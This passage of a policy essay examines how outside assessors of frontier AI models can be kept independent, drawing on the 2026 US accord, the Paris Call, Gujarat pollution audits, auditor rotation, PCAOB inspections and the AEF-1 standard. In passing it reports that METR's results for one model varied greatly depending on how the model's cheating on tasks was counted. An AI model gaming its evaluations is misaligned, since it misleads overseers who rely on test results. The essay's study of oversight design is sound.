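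Sending the outside assessor's report straight to a board committee is useful because it makes the report harder for managers to suppress. But the accord lets the company choose the assessor and doesn't require the company to publish anything. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord's text allows that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found that no means of enforcement had been announced and that Congress was still at an impasse over federal rules.

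The accord probably makes it a little more embarrassing for a company to have no outside assessor, but it does less to stop a company from replacing a strict assessor with a friendly one. Issuers in the credit ratings market had a similar freedom, because they needed a rating but could often choose who gave it.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on November 9, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news article published the next day, reported six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

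In the declaration, developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep almost any existing contract and still claim to honour the promise. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk.

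The declaration's most useful promise may be to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If every developer reported the same items, a missing result would be easier to notice, and developers would have more reason not to drop out of an assessment. But the declaration doesn't define "sensitive" or say who decides. If developers decide, they will control publication much as they do now. An outside body with access to the full results could at least check whether a finding needed to be secret or was only embarrassing.

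Governments also promised secure channels through which employees "and other relevant stakeholders" can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. That wording could cover assessors. The channels could help most in Britain, whose institute already receives advanced models before release. The declaration creates no legal rights, so the protection depends on what each government does next.

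## Rules that have made softening harder

The laws and pledges that now cover AI testing are too new for anyone to know whether they change what assessors report. Researchers have measured the effects of stricter rules in other fields, and the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed the auditors' terms at half the eligible factories in two industrial regions and left the rest unchanged.

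### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Factories that could pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and send the results to the factory and the regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some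 auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the economists that the reports were unreliable.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
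- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This made it possible to compare the two systems directly.

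| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the repeat readings exceeded it. By making up a figure just under the limit, an auditor could keep a plant out of trouble without reporting a suspiciously low reading. The last row is the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant minus the share that actually were.

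Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so better auditors taking over the work can't explain the improvement.

In the laboratory studies of unconscious bias, changing how people were paid made no significant difference to their estimates. Incentives mattered a great deal in Gujarat, probably because many of the false readings were deliberate. An auditor who invents a number can stop when the reward disappears, but one who sincerely sees things the client's way may not realize there is anything to correct. The Gujarat experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate concessions than about sympathy that builds over years of working together.

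Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the worst plants had the most reason to fear the regulator's response to an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

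### Four changes at once

Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some hints. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at one plant under the old rules also became more accurate at others, presumably because they realised somebody might check.

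Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package would have been much weaker alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat checks. Higher pay alone would let auditors pocket the difference. Random assignment at the old price would leave them without enough money to do the measurements. Their reasoning is persuasive, and it implies that copying only one part may not bring even a share of the result.

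The number of readings also mattered. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. At the same rate, an AI assessor that publishes two softened reports a year would face only a 36 percent chance. Raising that to 89 percent would require rechecking about two-thirds of all reports. Random checks therefore cost more as a deterrent for a handful of large assessments than for routine measurements.

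The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges' staff might have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

### Familiar auditors and who pays them

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, and when the factory rather than the brand paid for the inspection. They also reported fewer when the team was all male, or had less experience or training.

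The teams were not assigned at random, so differences between the factories may explain part of the result. For example, a factory that pays for its own inspection might be better run. The study separately examines measures that were tested together or not at all in Gujarat, and its results complicate the design of a rotation scheme. Replacing an inspector who knows the factory removes familiarity, but it can also remove experience. The ideal replacement is an experienced inspector who is new to the factory, and such people are hard to find in a small field.

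### Mandatory rotation

Evidence from financial auditing is mixed for the same reason. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Auditors served three-year terms for up to nine years, so in their final term they had no reappointment to seek. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that the accounts became more conservative in that term, as one would expect if the hope of reappointment had made auditors more accommodating. But Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years, probably because the new auditor was still learning the business.

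Rotating individuals within a firm may partly avoid this drawback. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied Chinese records of the corrections auditors required, and found more corrections in the last year before a partner had to hand over a client, and again in the successor's first year. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon read the files has a reason to tidy them up. The successor has no earlier decisions to defend, which should interrupt the gradual build-up of concessions that Moore and colleagues called moral seduction.

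After Enron, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making American companies change audit firms, but Congress required only that the lead partners rotate. Gujarat gives another reason to be cautious about rotation, because auditors there were falsely clearing 29 percent of readings even though they were already limited to three years per plant. Rotation does little good if the company picks the new auditor and every candidate knows what the company wants.

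### Inspecting the auditors

American audit firms used to review one another's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review around the time Enron collapsed. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits. They visit the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the client. It keeps criticism of a firm's internal quality controls private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then.

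Some foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in, so researchers could compare auditors of US-listed foreign companies who were subject to inspection with those who were not. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors subject to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The countries that refused may differ in other ways, but this comparison is still better than comparing audits before and after 2002, when so much else changed.

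Two decades of inspections haven't made poor audits rare. The board's staff reported serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023, though that figure overstates the general failure rate because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits.

An inspector needs access to the assessor's files. In AI testing, these would include the drafts, the developer's comments and the assessor's reasons for accepting them, which would best show whether anyone had softened a finding.

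### Printing the objection beside the finding

All of these rules put more distance between the assessor and the party assessed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, instead lets the agency respond and makes the exchange public. It sends the agency a draft and usually allows 7 to 30 days for comments. If the agency sends a formal letter, the GAO normally prints it in the report with its own response. The GAO corrects any facts the agency has shown to be wrong and explains why it disagrees on other points, so readers can judge both arguments.

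Under the GAO's practice, the lawyers in the earlier example who wanted to replace "likely" with "possible" in a pathogen warning would have to argue for the change in a public letter. Readers could then judge their case, so the assessor would look careless for ignoring good evidence, and the lawyers would be embarrassed to object without any.

The GAO's practice of printing agencies' objections has a gap, because agencies also send smaller "technical comments", and the GAO often reports only that it incorporated them as appropriate. A series of minor wording changes could be made this way without readers seeing any of them. The GAO is also in a much stronger position than an AI assessor, since it has a legal right to agencies' records and they can't choose another auditor. The case for printing objections rests on reasoning and long use, and nobody has tested it with an experiment like the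 one in Gujarat.

### Proposals for AI testing

Proposals to borrow such rules for AI predate most of today's testing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in finance, environmental protection and health for practices that could apply to algorithms. It concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold developers accountable, and that much would depend on institutional details such as who selects the auditors and what happens after a bad report.

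The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the think tank that later endorsed the Illinois bill, works on the same problem for the most advanced models. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by outsiders, who check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true and how well its models and conduct measure up to the standards that apply. AVERI's scheme has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. If developers had to state the level, readers would learn how thoroughly the auditor had been able to investigate, which they can't tell from a statement that outsiders tested the model.

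Apollo Research's September 2026 principles start from a more basic problem, which is that assessors may lack access and influence. Gujarat's auditors could largely count on both, because the court had ordered the audits and a regulator could act on them.

Several proposals address how assessors are paid. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have the leading developers pay into a common fund, much like the central pool in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to both accredit and fund assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) examines how to separate the payer from the assessor, and how a fund should choose which qualified organisations to support.

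*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating assessors to protect against familiarity and capture when the same assessor returns repeatedly. It also warns that a developer with too much control over assessors' notes and records could undermine their independence. One possible safeguard is to have a third party hold the notes in escrow, which would keep secrets off assessors' laptops while preserving the evidence a later inspector would need.

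The table sets these proposals beside what AI programmes do now.

| Measure | Use in AI testing | Proposal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer picks the assessor | The EU's AI Office may appoint experts; the main voluntary programmes leave the choice to developers | *Key Institutional Considerations* considers how a fund could choose | Few qualified assessors, most with one specialty |
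| Pay from a common pool | None; donors partly fill this role | Tech Policy Press; Federation of American Scientists | Developers must agree to contribute, or a law must make them |
| Repeat measurements | Outsiders can rerun some tests after release | The Frontier Model Forum describes how to do it | Secrecy before release; no agreed measurement |
| Bonus for accuracy | None known | No prominent one | No true value against which to score a judgement of risk |
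| Rotation | No fixed schedule known | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Few assessors know the work |
| Public inspection of assessors | None known | Accreditation by a clearinghouse would be a first step | No settled standards for an inspector to apply |
| Objections printed beside findings | Occasional partial versions | The AI Evaluator Forum asks for something similar | Objections may contain secrets |

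### Why Gujarat's package is hard to copy

Random assignment needs several assessors who can do the same job. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them wanted to join the experiment than it could use. If only one or two organisations can measure how well a model works on its own for long periods, a lottery will keep picking the same ones. Training more assessors would help, and so would letting an outside body choose from a short list, which would at least prevent a developer from avoiding strict assessors.

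A common pool would stop any single developer from threatening an assessor's income, but developers as a group also have an interest in mild findings. Tech Policy Press suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund by bringing its founding members together and providing the first money. If the forum also decided who received the money, assessors would still depend on developers as a group for their income. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the pool and assigned the work, and the plants had no say in either.

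METR has plenty of donors, so losing funding is a smaller problem for it than losing access to models. An auditor in Gujarat could risk angering a plant because a lottery decided where it worked next. The equivalent for an AI assessor would be a guarantee that it won't lose access to the next model over an unfavourable report. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that would continue after unflattering findings, but funding can't make a developer share its next model.

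Repeat measurements face the most technical difficulties. The Frontier Model Forum recommends focusing them on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and says they often expose mistakes in the original work. But the second team needs almost the same version of the model and full details of the first test, including the exact prompts, and the developer may consider some of this too sensitive to share. Advanced models also give different answers to the same question on different runs.

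In Gujarat, two people measuring the same chimney with the same equipment would get similar readings, so a large gap was strong evidence of cheating. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted the model's cheating, so two honest teams could differ that much without either having conceded anything to the developer. Checks would be more informative if assessors fixed the counting rules in advance and kept complete transcripts, so a second team could rescore the same attempts even if it couldn't rerun them.

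Developers have promised little about letting outsiders replicate their evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published safety plans against a list of good practices. One plan scored 25 percent for replication by outsiders because the developer offered to work with them on testing safeguards only if it thought a release warranted it, and did not explicitly commit to having any evaluation repeated.

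Printed objections avoid most of these difficulties. They need no extra assessors or agreed measurement, and a developer could redact secrets from its own letter. OpenAI came close to this when it published its reasons for rejecting some of the assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss, as did METR when it released both versions of its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The September letter asks companies to let assessors share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from company employees'. A standard clause in every contract could make printing objections routine rather than an occasional courtesy.

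### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard, is the proposal that assessors have begun to use. It includes a checklist for the assessor to fill in. METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Its disclosures make arrangements easier to compare. The standard also requires that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the assessor.

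Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the checklist for asking only whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. This misses people who have just left the company, finished a consulting job there or received an offer. Scientific journals usually ask about the past several years, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that METR could truthfully answer "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic, although one team member had discussed a job with the company during the work.

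METR disclosed those discussions even though the checklist didn't require it to. The checklist is too narrow, because a standard exists partly for assessors who are less forthcoming. Adding questions about recent employment, consulting and job offers would easily close this gap.

Ownership by a competitor is a harder case. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar Goodfire from the work. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a competitor's stake would give an assessor more reason to be harsh than lenient. American cardiology associations handle a similar conflict by letting an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

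Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address the developer's control over future access. This is probably AEF-1's most important limit, and better disclosure would not remove it. Readers can learn from a checklist that an assessor hopes to be invited back, but that is true of almost every assessor that works with developers.

### Would strict rules end voluntary access?

A developer may decide to have no outside assessor if it must accept a randomly chosen one, surprise checks and a public record of its objections. The developer in the invented bargaining example similarly sometimes preferred no report to a strict one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises the opposite danger, that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Keeping the rules weak enough to suit every developer can create such a system.

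Stricter audit rules in Gujarat did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted an audit. In the first year, 70 percent of plants under the new rules submitted one, compared with 74 percent under the old rules. In the second year, the figures were 70 and 64 percent. These audits were compulsory, and a plant that failed to submit one risked losing its water and electricity. Even so, about three in ten plants submitted nothing, and Duflo and colleagues saw signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old rules. Under a voluntary scheme, more companies would probably fail to take part, especially those with the most to hide.

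DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing American public companies after the 2002 law tightened the rules. On average, these firms had done poorer work than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter auditors. Strictness can also attract customers. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that foreign audit firms gained between 4 and 6 percent in market share after the PCAOB published inspection reports on them, while firms it had not inspected lost share. Companies that wanted investors to trust their accounts apparently valued an auditor that the PCAOB had inspected. An AI developer that sells to banks or hospitals, or is about to sell shares to the public, could have a similar reason to prefer a strict assessor.

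The objection is therefore stronger against some rules than others. A developer that already lets METR or Apollo describe the limits of their work gives up little more by letting them print its objections, and assessors can ask their own staff about job offers without anyone's consent. Developers would have to concede much more to accept random assignment and repeat tests of unreleased models, and they could refuse today with almost no consequences. In Gujarat, a court order kept the plants in the system while the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. The European Union has the nearest equivalent for AI, because its AI Office can already demand access and appoint the experts. The office could choose them at random from a list of qualified assessors and have a second team repeat part of the work, if it can find enough people to do both.
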